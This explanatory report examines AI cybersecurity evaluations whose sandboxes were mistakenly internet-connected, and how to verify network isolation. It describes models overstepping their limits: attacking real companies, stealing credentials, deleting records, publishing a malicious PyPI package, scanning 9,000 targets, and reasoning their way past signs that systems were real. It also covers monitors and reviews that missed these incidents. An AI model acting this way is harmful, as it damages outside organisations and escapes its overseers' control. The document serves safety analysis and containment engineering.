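Three days after Oligo's second report, Anyscale announced a built-in token check for Ray and acknowledged that Ray had previously relied on infrastructure controls (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). According to Ray's documentation, the check is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. In version 2.59, someone who starts a cluster from the command line without a token gets a warning, but the cluster still runs unprotected.

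Ray's developers say the tokens supplement an isolated network but do not replace it. Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform now automatically isolates the network of every Ray cluster a user creates.

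## The tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests unreleased AI models by having them attack simulated computer networks. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Irregular told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The network was in fact connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew until late July 2026. By then, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

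### What the models did outside

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents. In the earliest, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic found this incident last and has studied it less closely than the other three. Its preliminary view is that this incident was no more severe than the others.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs of one test. Its simulated target was a fictional company whose name matched the domain of a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the target, it attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a production database containing several hundred rows. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious effect on any outsider, and in September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

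Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, expecting a fictional company's machines to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was the scanner mentioned earlier, which belonged to a security company the model hadn't known existed. The model used credentials from the scanner to get into that company's database.

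The fourth model, which Anthropic built for internal research, couldn't reach its simulated target either. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's web application through well-known weaknesses. It stopped after finding that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

OpenAI's case closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a fictional target's name had matched a real domain, and that its model had exploited a basic weakness in the real website and operated the site with credentials it found. The same announcement covers a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, but those testers had turned on internet access deliberately.

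Meta disclosed its own incident on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model exploited a vulnerability during a test in early July, read information and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that the model guessed passwords in one run, and in two others searched the web for the target's name and found login details in public code repositories. Google says the model stopped each time it recognised a real company. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information.

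Google had known about the breaches since late July but confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. It said the event didn't warrant disclosure because the model had caused no damage, and compared it to a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty has agreed to let people test its systems.

Adding up these accounts doesn't give a reliable count of victims. Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same real domain, so one company may appear in more than one developer's disclosure.

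### How Anthropic found its incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July, it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gained internet access. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day, it had identified three incidents.

Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Irregular then told OpenAI on 29 July and Google around the same time. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Anthropic's review therefore led to all the later disclosures.

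The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Staff found the missed runs, which included the January incident, in August while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR.

Anthropic then searched far more widely, covering about 481 million transcripts. These included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as reinforcement learning environments. The search had two stages:

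1. A scan of every transcript looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts for harmful activity.

This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It was better designed than the July review because it checked all the transcripts for traces of a connection, including those from tests that should have had no internet access. A list of tests thought to be connected can miss those connected by mistake.

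The result still depends on Claude's judgement of 9.2 million transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but is weak evidence of how many unknown ones it could have missed. METR's investigation may provide a better check, since its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

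### How long the connection was open

The incidents show that at least some of Irregular's tests had unintended internet access in January, April, May and early July. The first and last incidents were at least five months apart. Irregular says it fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July.

Nobody has said publicly when the fault first appeared or whether it was present throughout. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for a set of evaluations, each with thousands of simulations, and it varies the settings between experiments. The same faulty configuration may have returned with each new model, or some rounds may have been properly cut off from the internet. Anthropic's wider search can't show which happened, because a model could have had internet access for a whole run without doing anything serious enough to count as an incident.

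Some news reports give a shorter period. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the breaches to May, and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* suggests that Google's may have been the earliest. Both accounts conflict with Anthropic's incident, which happened in January.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said in November that the company had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. The breaches happened over months, so he presumably meant the day Irregular learned of them. If the repair took less than a day, the fault was probably simple, and leaving it uncorrected for months is harder to excuse.

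### What is not public about the setting

The companies agree that the models didn't have to break through a working barrier, but they describe the cause in different ways.

| Source | Cause of the connection | Extent of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July and September | A misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration | Initially three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario, then a fourth |
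| OpenAI, August | A misconfigured test environment | One incident, with related ones at other developers |
| Irregular, August | Internet access that it made available unintentionally | One underlying issue, from one evaluation scenario |
| Google, September | A connection left open by mistake | Three companies, during one exercise |
| Lahav, November | Human error and time pressure, so that "isolation guards" were not set up as intended | Specific tests |

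None of these accounts identifies which setting was wrong. A default-deny rule may have been missing or applied to the wrong machines. Somebody may have forgotten to remove an exception, or a template may have copied the same mistake into several tests. Bloomberg notes that Lahav has disclosed few technical details, and that his 11,000-word post in August didn't address them. Other testing companies therefore can't check their own networks for the same fault.

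It also isn't clear which machines had the connection. In the Opus 4.7 test, the evaluation container had direct internet access. Elsewhere, Anthropic refers to the machines that Claude "accessed as part of the evaluation", which could include simulated targets. If a target was connected, the case would resemble the earlier Kubernetes example, where the policy closed off the agent's pod but left the target's pod connected.

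"Misunderstanding" and "misconfiguration" may describe different failures. If Irregular meant to close the network but left out a rule, it could have found the fault by comparing the running network with its own design. If Irregular deliberately allowed internet access in a test that Anthropic believed was closed, the network would have matched Irregular's design, and someone would have had to compare it with Anthropic's prompt to notice the problem.

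Lahav's explanation fits the first possibility better. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also gives some support to the second. It calls controlled internet access "at times critical" for realistic tests and promises clearer agreement with customers about how each test works. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests and won't restore it until it has a new containment process. This suggests that some of its tests had access on purpose. A company that runs both connected and closed tests can easily mix up their settings.

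It is also unclear who was responsible. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta about Meta's sandboxing and containment, although the faulty environment belonged to Irregular. Constantin calls the affair a matter of supplier management rather than four developers losing control of their models. That describes the cause fairly, but managing suppliers was the developers' job. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

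### Irregular's account of a single issue

Irregular published its explanation on 14 August, saying that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and that the various disclosures don't describe materially separate incidents. It made the same argument in September when Google's breaches became public.

The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a production database at a medium-sized company. Irregular gave the models the fictional company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. A few runs went to the real domain instead. In one, the model also went to a site with a similar name and collected publicly posted credentials.

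This fits the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI incidents well, and probably Google's attack on the company with the matching name. It doesn't explain the malicious Python package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Anthropic says each of the three incidents it disclosed in July involved a different fictional scenario. Anthropic's and Irregular's accounts are compatible only if "one issue" means a network fault that several scenarios shared. Even if a single fault caused all the incidents, Irregular's claim about a single scenario seems to be wrong for the full set.

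The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports similar criticism from Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey. Woodward says that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. Irregular claimed there was a single incident but also described internet access as a problem behind many incidents at multiple organisations, which Woodward says is a contradiction. The company gave no total, only phrases such as "a handful".

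Woodward also objects to the way Irregular explains the overlap between the fictional name and the real domain. He identifies three explanations in the post:

- "Human oversight" implies that Irregular's checking process failed.
- The statement that the domain "was not widely known" implies that the overlap was hard to avoid.
- The warning that people register new domains all the time implies that the overlap may have appeared after Irregular designed the test.

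He says only one of these can be the actual cause, and that the post doesn't identify it. This matters because one of Irregular's proposed remedies, repeatedly rechecking old tests, would directly address only the last.

His objection is slightly too strict, since a careless check is more likely to miss an obscure domain. Irregular also presents the point about new domains as a general lesson and doesn't claim that it happened here. But obscurity is a poor excuse, because a name lookup can find an active website even if few people visit it. Irregular could help settle the question by publishing the dates when it designed the test and when the domain was registered.

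A better name check would have prevented only some of the incidents, because the others didn't depend on a matching name. Irregular could have avoided the overlap by using a domain ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, though this would have made the scenario less realistic.

The Record also reports that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified the affected outsiders, but Irregular's post says it made sure they were notified. The post's opening summary says Irregular waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", so a reader in August would reasonably have concluded that no more developers would be named. Further down, however, the post refers only to "some of the relevant parties", and Google didn't confirm its breaches for another five weeks.

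### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models had believed the prompt and treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

Anthropic now identifies two kinds of misaligned behavior in the incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

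The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript after changing the information it saw. Clearer signs of a real network made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did unless they were unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could evidently interpret the signs correctly when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

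Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was a permitted target, partly because the open connection let it reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The research model tested the network for a long time and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, which Anthropic initially presented as an encouraging sign. But the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

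This result is also a reason for caution about Google's incidents. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini "acted appropriately" because it stopped in all three. But Gemini stopped only after getting into each company's systems, and three runs are too few to show that it would reliably stop.

Irregular argues that the attacks on the real domain show nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was poorly secured and most leading models could have exploited it. That may be true of hacking ability, but Anthropic found large differences in the models' willingness to cause harm. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated,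 so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic's two explanations are compatible. The network fault let attacks reach real companies, and the models' behavior determined which of the connected runs became attacks. Irregular estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations became attacks.

### What isolation would have prevented

Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The evidence strongly supports this, because every attack needed a connection to an outside address, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment in the three incidents it reported in July.

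Partial restrictions would have given uneven protection. The table shows their likely effects on Anthropic's three better-documented incidents, assuming the rules worked and the models found no other route.

| Outbound policy | Attack on the company with the matching name | Malicious package | Scan of 9,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Downloads from PyPI only | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
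| Full access to PyPI only | Blocked | Blocked unless the model already had an account | Blocked |
| Web access to any destination | Possible | Possible | Possible for web services |

The third row depends on how Mythos 5 got its PyPI account. It needed an email address, and it tried several outside services before it found a provider that worked. If it had been able to reach only PyPI, it couldn't have registered that way. Limiting access to PyPI would still be a fragile defence, because Mythos 5 could have used a stray credential inside the test instead of registering an account.

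The models' behavior on a closed network is harder to predict. Opus 4.7 and the research model had both failed to reach their simulated targets, so they might have been unable to complete the exercise with the internet blocked. When OpenAI's agents had their connections blocked, they got out through a permitted package service. In Anthropic's later tests, some tasks could not be completed without probing or breaking out of the sandbox, and Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. Irregular's environment might therefore have needed more than a rule against direct connections, especially if it contained a shared service with its own internet access.

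Clearer instructions would probably have helped less than blocking outbound traffic by default. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. Later reruns support this for Opus 4.7, which responded to clues about authorisation. They support it less for Mythos 5, which continued despite clearer signs that the network was real. The UK's AI Security Institute named the permitted networks in its prompt, and some models still went beyond them. Anthropic also found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have stopped the three main incidents, but hacking tests usually run without classifiers.

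A closed network would have protected the outsiders, but Anthropic might then have missed how the models behaved. Its pre-release checks had shown no sign of misalignment this severe, and they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated signals and had no intended solution within its scope. If the network had blocked the attacks, the main evidence would have been failed connections in a log and the models' transcripts, and someone would still have had to read both.

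## Why an open connection goes unnoticed

The open connection in Irregular's tests went undiscovered for months, and neither Irregular nor its customers learned of it from an alarm or a failed job. People usually notice a wrongly blocked connection quickly because it stops their work, but a wrongly open one causes no trouble until somebody misuses it.

### Which mistakes people report

| Connection | If the network allows it | If the network blocks it |
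|---|---|---|
| One that the job needs | The job runs | The job fails and its owner complains |
| One that should be impossible | The job runs | The job runs |

The bottom row is the same in both columns, so someone who only watches whether jobs run can't tell a closed network from an open one.

*Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, reports that in access control generally, users contact an administrator when a system refuses their request but rarely notice or complain about permissions they don't need. Excess access also doesn't slow or crash a system, so tools that find other configuration errors by those symptoms are little help, according to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023). Shen gives the example of Capital One, a US bank, which discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the original misconfiguration.

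Wrongly opened connections therefore accumulate. Suppose a cluster's administrators wrongly block one connection and wrongly open another each month. If they fix each wrong block within days but never learn about the wrongly opened connections, after two years the cluster will have 24 of them and almost no wrong blocks.

The repairs can also create openings. An administrator can fix a stalled job with a narrow exception or a broad one, and either ends the complaint. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) attributes much of the trial and error in these repairs to poor feedback from the software. Shen and colleagues report that 38.1 per cent of the cases in that study introduced a security misconfiguration. At that rate, repairing the 24 wrong blocks in the example would add about nine openings. The study covers access rules in general, so the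 rate for a cluster's firewall could be quite different.

Better information about a blocked request makes a narrow fix more likely. Shen and colleagues gave five real access problems to 20 people, 11 of them system professionals and the rest graduate students. Without the researchers' diagnostic tool, 44 per cent of the fixes were insecure; with it, 2 per cent were. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, a study of 32 administrators, clearer log messages about refused requests cut the number of insecure fixes from 27 to one. A firewall that silently drops packets gives an engineer very little information about what was blocked. If the firewall logs the destination and the rule that blocked it, the engineer can write an exception for that destination alone.

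### What ordinary tests leave out

An engineer who sets up an evaluation normally checks that the sandbox can install its packages and that the harness can reach the model. Those checks would also pass on a network with no restrictions.

Excess permissions often stay in place until a permission review, a red team (people who attack a system to test it) or a real incident exposes them, according to *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025). The paper's tool sends the same requests to a web application before and after a configuration change and lists those whose results differ. In tests on changes the researchers made deliberately, replaying requests from old access logs detected at most 80 per cent of the effects, while generating every combination of user, file and action detected all of them. Access logs contain only requests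 that somebody has made, so they are a poor guide to forbidden paths that nobody has tried.

The tool also found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of 193 public configurations. In one configuration, an administrator had tried to hide database files from the public by blocking names that ended in ".sql". The rule blocked those files but not a compressed copy ending in ".sql.gz", which contained user data and details of administrators' accounts. A test that requested an ordinary ".sql" file would have passed. A test of an outbound block can miss a gap in the same way, for example by trying a website only over IPv4 when the gap is in IPv6.

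To test for forbidden connections, an operator also needs a list of connections that should be impossible, and that list can't come from the settings under test. Some tools in Shen's survey work without such a list by learning what is normal from existing settings or access records, an approach that relies on most of them being correct. Such a tool might find one open sandbox among a hundred closed ones, but if a shared template had opened all hundred, it would treat the open connection as normal.

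### A written statement in place of a check

In Irregular's tests for Anthropic, the prompt included a statement that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic describes the prompt as its own, but Irregular owned and controlled the network. Neither company checked the statement against the running network, and each could have assumed that the other had done so.

The statement probably also made the open connection harder to find. A model that believes it is offline has less reason to try outside addresses, so it would have used the connection less. When a model did reach the internet, it could explain away what it saw. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack if this was the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' certificates, and partly because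 the systems' clocks showed 2026. Anyone who trusted the prompt could have read the transcript and reached the same conclusion.

Someone who doubted the prompt would have found plenty of evidence in that transcript, because few simulations would include all the services that appear in it. Mythos 5 needed an email address for PyPI, so it looked for a free phone service and tried to get money for a paid one before it found an email provider that didn't ask for a phone number.

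### One incident in 10,000 runs

Reading a sample of transcripts was unlikely to reveal the open connection, because the models rarely attacked anyone through it. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of turns.

Take 1 in 10,000 as the rate, and suppose that a company runs 100,000 simulations and its reviewers read a random 1 per cent of them. About ten of the 100,000 runs will contain an incident. The reviewers read 1,000 runs, so they can expect to see 0.1 incidents. Their chance of seeing none is

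(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.90

Reading more runs improves the odds, but slowly:

| Runs read | Expected incidents seen | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, if reviewers recognise only half the incidents they read | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |

The first row may be the most realistic, since a reviewer who stops after the first hundred turns would miss most incidents.

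In its July review of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into an outsider's systems. This suggests an even lower rate of about one in 23,500, although the review missed the runs that included the January incident. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 runs would have about a 96 per cent chance of seeing no break-ins.

A clean sample is also weak evidence that nothing happened. If reviewers read 1,000 random runs and find no incidents, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. There could still be almost 300 incidents in 100,000 runs.

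A connectivity probe tries to open a forbidden connection, so it can find an open path even if the model rarely misbehaves. If the first run had an open path, one attempt from the right machine would have exposed it before the model issued any commands. In the Opus 4.7 test, the evaluation container had direct internet access, so an attempt from there should have succeeded.

A single probe is less reliable if the fault is intermittent. If one run in 20 is connected at random, a probe in the first run has a 5 per cent chance of finding the fault. Probing each of the first 100 runs raises the chance to more than 99 per cent.

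### Forbidden attacks among permitted ones

Software can scan every transcript, but in a hacking test it has to distinguish forbidden attacks from permitted ones. Irregular says existing monitoring products and most classifiers also flag most of a model's permitted attacks.

Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of runs with a real incident and 90 per cent of runs without one. In 100,000 runs with ten incidents, it would raise about 90,000 alerts, and nine of them would be real. An operator would find incidents just as often by picking runs at random. Even if the monitor flagged only 1 per cent of the runs without an incident, it would raise about 1,000 false alerts for the nine real ones.

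Irregular compares the task to finding a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack". The comparison fits a log of the model's actions, since an attack on a real website can use the same commands as an attack on a simulated one. It fits network traffic less well, because the two attacks have different destinations. If a test is supposed to be closed, any completed connection to the internet is a fault, even if the model does nothing harmful with it. Reviewers can't always tell from a transcript whether a connection reached the internet, because simulations often include realistic details. Traffic records from the gateway would show whether the packets had left the network.

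The victims could also have raised the alarm, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't detected the break-ins. The models had got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. Organisations with those weaknesses probably watch their logs less closely, so the easiest victims may also be the least likely to report an attack. Hugging Face, which has far more technical expertise than most website owners, did discover the intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

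An outside organisation can detect an attack without identifying the test behind it, since it may see only the address of a gateway or relay. PyPI's removal of the malicious package, for example, didn't alert Anthropic or Irregular to the open connection.

### The contractor's line at Davis-Besse

Open connections also went unnoticed in older, non-AI networks. On 25 January 2003, Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), infected the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The corporate firewall blocked UDP port 1434, which the worm used to spread. But a consultant who supplied software to the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice to other plants (NRC, 2003), the worm came from a server at the consultant's company, entered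 the corporate network through that line, and then reached the plant's network.

The plant lost its display of safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and its process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Its control and protection systems kept working, and the reactor had no fuel in it. An outbound rule at the plant wouldn't have kept the worm out, because it came from outside. But the plant had the same weakness described earlier for outbound traffic, a second route that bypasses a working block.

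The NRC didn't say when the consultant installed the line. In February 2002, the NRC had issued an order warning plants about outside connections that bypass their protections. Congressman Edward Markey wrote in a letter to the NRC that the line reportedly stayed in place after the order (Markey, 2003). If so, it was open for at least 11 months.

FirstEnergy discovered the line because the Slammer worm produced so much traffic that computers on the site could no longer communicate. An intruder who generated little traffic could have used the same line without disrupting anyone's work, and FirstEnergy might have taken much longer to find it.

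FirstEnergy's IT staff had handled the February 2002 order but hadn't told the plant's computer engineers. Markey accused them of falsely claiming to have dealt with the problem, and asked whether the NRC would confirm such changes in future instead of relying on assurances. The NRC's notice supports the milder interpretation that the two groups failed to communicate. In either case, people treated the order as complete while the line was still connected. FirstEnergy later required staff to document every external connection, and installed a firewall between the corporate and plant networks.

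### Links between industrial and office networks

Davis-Besse was probably not unusual. At a U.S. House hearing in May 2011, Sean McGurk of the Department of Homeland Security described hundreds of assessments at private companies. He said the department had never found a company whose operations network, which controls its equipment, was separate from its business network. It found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

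McGurk didn't say how long the connections had existed or how many the companies already knew about, so some may have been deliberate. The assessments were voluntary, and some companies had asked for help with an intrusion, so the companies assessed may not have been typical. Still, the numbers suggest that an operator could easily overestimate a network's isolation, since a company with 11 connections could find and close ten of them and still have a connected network.

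In these cases, nothing had to break first, because the assessment teams were there to look for weaknesses.

### Equifax's inactive monitor

At Equifax, a US credit reporting company, a device that inspected network traffic for a system called ACIS stopped working when a security certificate expired. The House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) says the device was inactive for 19 months, though official accounts disagree about the duration.

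Attackers broke into Equifax on 13 May 2017 and were active for 76 days. They found a file of unencrypted passwords, used it to get into 48 other databases, and found unencrypted personal data 265 times. Equifax didn't see them transfer this data out. When it renewed the certificate on 29 July, it immediately noticed suspicious traffic.

If the 19-month figure is right, the device had been inactive for about 16 months before the attack began. Traffic evidently kept flowing uninspected, so customers and employees had no reason to complain. If the device had blocked everything it couldn't inspect, the outage would probably have led Equifax to renew the certificate within a day or so. This is a strong argument for having the monitor on a closed AI cluster block any traffic it can't inspect, since interrupting a training run usually does less harm than interrupting a public service.

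The device was part of a wider problem. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

### Unseen faults and unheeded warnings

| Case | How long the fault lasted | What revealed it | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
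| Irregular's tests | At least five months between the first and last known incidents | Anthropic's retrospective review | Evidence in transcripts, apparently unread |
| Davis-Besse | Unknown, but reportedly at least 11 months | An outage that the worm caused | The NRC's order of February 2002 |
| Industrial networks | Unknown | Government assessments | None mentioned in the testimony |
| Equifax | 19 months, according to the House committee | Renewal of the certificate | The certificate's expiry date |

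There is no public evidence that anyone at Irregular knew about the open connection before Anthropic's review. Equifax could have predicted its fault from the certificate's expiry date, but the House committee's findings don't mention anyone noticing that its monitoring device had stopped working. A simple routine check of the connection at Irregular and of the device at Equifax could have found these faults.

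At Davis-Besse, the IT staff had a written warning about this type of connection, and at OpenAI, an alert in June 2026 led responders to the agents' misuse of the package service. More monitoring would have helped either organisation little unless the information reached someone with the authority to close the connection.

The same asymmetry can affect people who do receive a warning. If they stop a run, the lost work is obvious and its owners will complain, whereas letting it continue usually causes no visible harm that day, even when the warning was correct.

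## Checking that a closed network is closed

An operator can look for open connections in two ways without waiting for a model to misuse one. The first is to calculate from the network's configuration which destinations a sandbox could reach. This can cover every address, but it depends on an accurate description of the network. The second is a connectivity probe, which tries forbidden connections from inside the sandbox. A probe tests the real network, but only for the destinations that somebody thought to try.

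### Calculating what the rules allow

The protocol, addresses and ports that a firewall usually checks take up 104 bits of a packet's header, which allows about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> combinations. Nobody can test those one at a time, so analysis tools work with groups of packets that the network treats alike.

Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, treat a header as a row of bits and describe a group of headers with a pattern, in which x stands for either 0 or 1. The pattern 10xx, for example, covers 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011. The method relies on two main operations:

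- Intersection finds the packets that two patterns share, so 10xx ∩ 1x1x = 101x. The result is empty if one pattern has a 0 where the other has a 1.
- Difference removes one pattern from another, so 0xxx − 01xx = 00xx.

The tool treats each router or firewall as a function that takes a set of packets and returns the set that comes out, with any header changes. Following the reachability formula from earlier, it starts with every packet the sandbox could send, applies the functions along each path and combines the results. If no packets are left at the far end, the sandbox can't reach it. Otherwise, the tool works backwards to find which packets the sandbox would have to send and which rules let them through.

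Suppose addresses have only four bits, so there are 16 of them. Those beginning with 0 are inside the cluster, and those beginning with 1 are on the internet. The operator wants the sandbox to reach only one outside address, 1000, which belongs to the model's API. Traffic passes through a filter on the host and then a router. The router can send it to the internal network, to a filtered gateway, or to an old storage link that also leads to the internet.

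| Step | Rule | Packets affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host filter, rule 1 | Deny 01xx (management machines) | 01xx | Dropped |
| Host filter, rule 2 | Allow 0xxx (internal addresses) | 0xxx − 01xx = 00xx | Go to the router |
| Host filter, rule 3 | Allow 10xx (the API provider's range) | 10xx | Go to the router |
| Host filter, rule 4 | Deny everything else | 11xx | Dropped |
| Router, route 1 | Send 0xxx to the internal network | 00xx | Stay inside |
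| Router, route 2 | Send 101x to the storage link | 10xx ∩ 101x = 101x | Reach the internet |
| Router, route 3 | Send the rest to the gateway | 10xx − 101x = 100x | Go to the gateway |
| Gateway filter | Allow only 1000 | 100x ∩ 1000 = 1000 | Reach the internet |

The sandbox can reach three outside addresses: 1000, 1010 and 1011. Only 1000 is permitted, so the gap is 1010 and 1011, written 101x. Working backwards, the tool would trace the gap to the storage route and rule 3 of the host filter, which allows the provider's whole range although the sandbox needs only one address. Correcting either would close the gap. Somebody who tested the network by trying only 1001 and 1100 would have found both blocked and missed the gap.

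### What these tools have found

Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown analysed Stanford University's backbone network, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. On a laptop, their tool took 151 seconds to build a model of the network and about 13 seconds to work out which packets could get from one part of it to another. They used it to confirm that the network enforced every restriction that administrators had noted in the configuration file for traffic between the student dormitories and the computer science department.

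The tool also found 12 paths on which packets could loop until they expired. Each virtual network involved had its own loop protection, but packets could still loop by crossing from one network to another. Network managers told the researchers that they kept many old restrictions because they were afraid to remove them. With a tool like this, a manager can calculate the effect of deleting a rule before deleting it, which would also help with forgotten outbound exceptions.

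Header space analysis uses forwarding tables from running devices. The tool Batfish calculates them from the configuration files instead, so engineers can check a change before making it. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, which introduced Batfish, reports many faults in two large university networks. The operators confirmed that most were configuration errors and fixed several within a day of hearing about them.

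*Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes running a later version of Batfish on 11 real networks with between 75 and 2,735 devices. The analysis took only minutes, even on networks with thousands of devices. One engineer had planned to change two devices at the edge of a network, but after checking several versions of the plan with Batfish, found that ten devices needed changes.

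Batfish can also check whether all traffic between two places passes through a chosen device. An AI company could use this to confirm that every outbound path from its sandboxes goes through the filtering gateway. In the four-bit example, that check would have found the storage link even without a list of permitted addresses.

Some organisations run Batfish periodically on their latest configuration, which catches changes made outside the normal review process. Brown and colleagues say such changes are common in most networks. The first analysis of an old network always finds errors, but engineers often postpone fixing those that don't look serious, because a repair can cause another fault. They are more willing to fix new errors immediately. An operator who plans to postpone the first set of repairs should therefore check it for outbound gaps beforehand.

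Amazon built a similar tool, Tiros, for the networks that customers set up in its cloud. In *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, Backes, Bayless and colleagues tested it on 10,000 randomly selected network snapshots from December 2018. The faster of its two main logic engines took a median of 1.39 seconds and at most 2.6 seconds. The same engine could usually handle artificial networks of 100,000 virtual machines, but one network of 10,000 took almost an hour because it had so many separate paths.

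Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund, worked with Amazon on a version that checks new network designs before they go into use. It looks for any path through which an intruder could send data out. An AI company would want to run a similar check on a default-deny cluster.

Microsoft uses this kind of analysis in Azure, its cloud. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes SecGuru, which has checked access rules since 2013, and a newer tool, RCDC, which checks forwarding tables. RCDC uses the network's design to work out what each device should do, then checks each device separately, so it doesn't need an up-to-date picture of the whole network. According to Microsoft's *Network verification*, RCDC covers all the company's datacentres and sends more than 5 billion queries a day to a theorem prover.

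*Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* explains that SecGuru can also compare two sets of rules and summarise the traffic they treat differently. Operators can use this to find configuration drift by comparing the rules in use with the intended ones.

Most of these accounts come from the tools' own developers. They give good evidence that the method is fast enough for very large networks, but little evidence of how many faults it misses.

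### Where the calculation can be wrong

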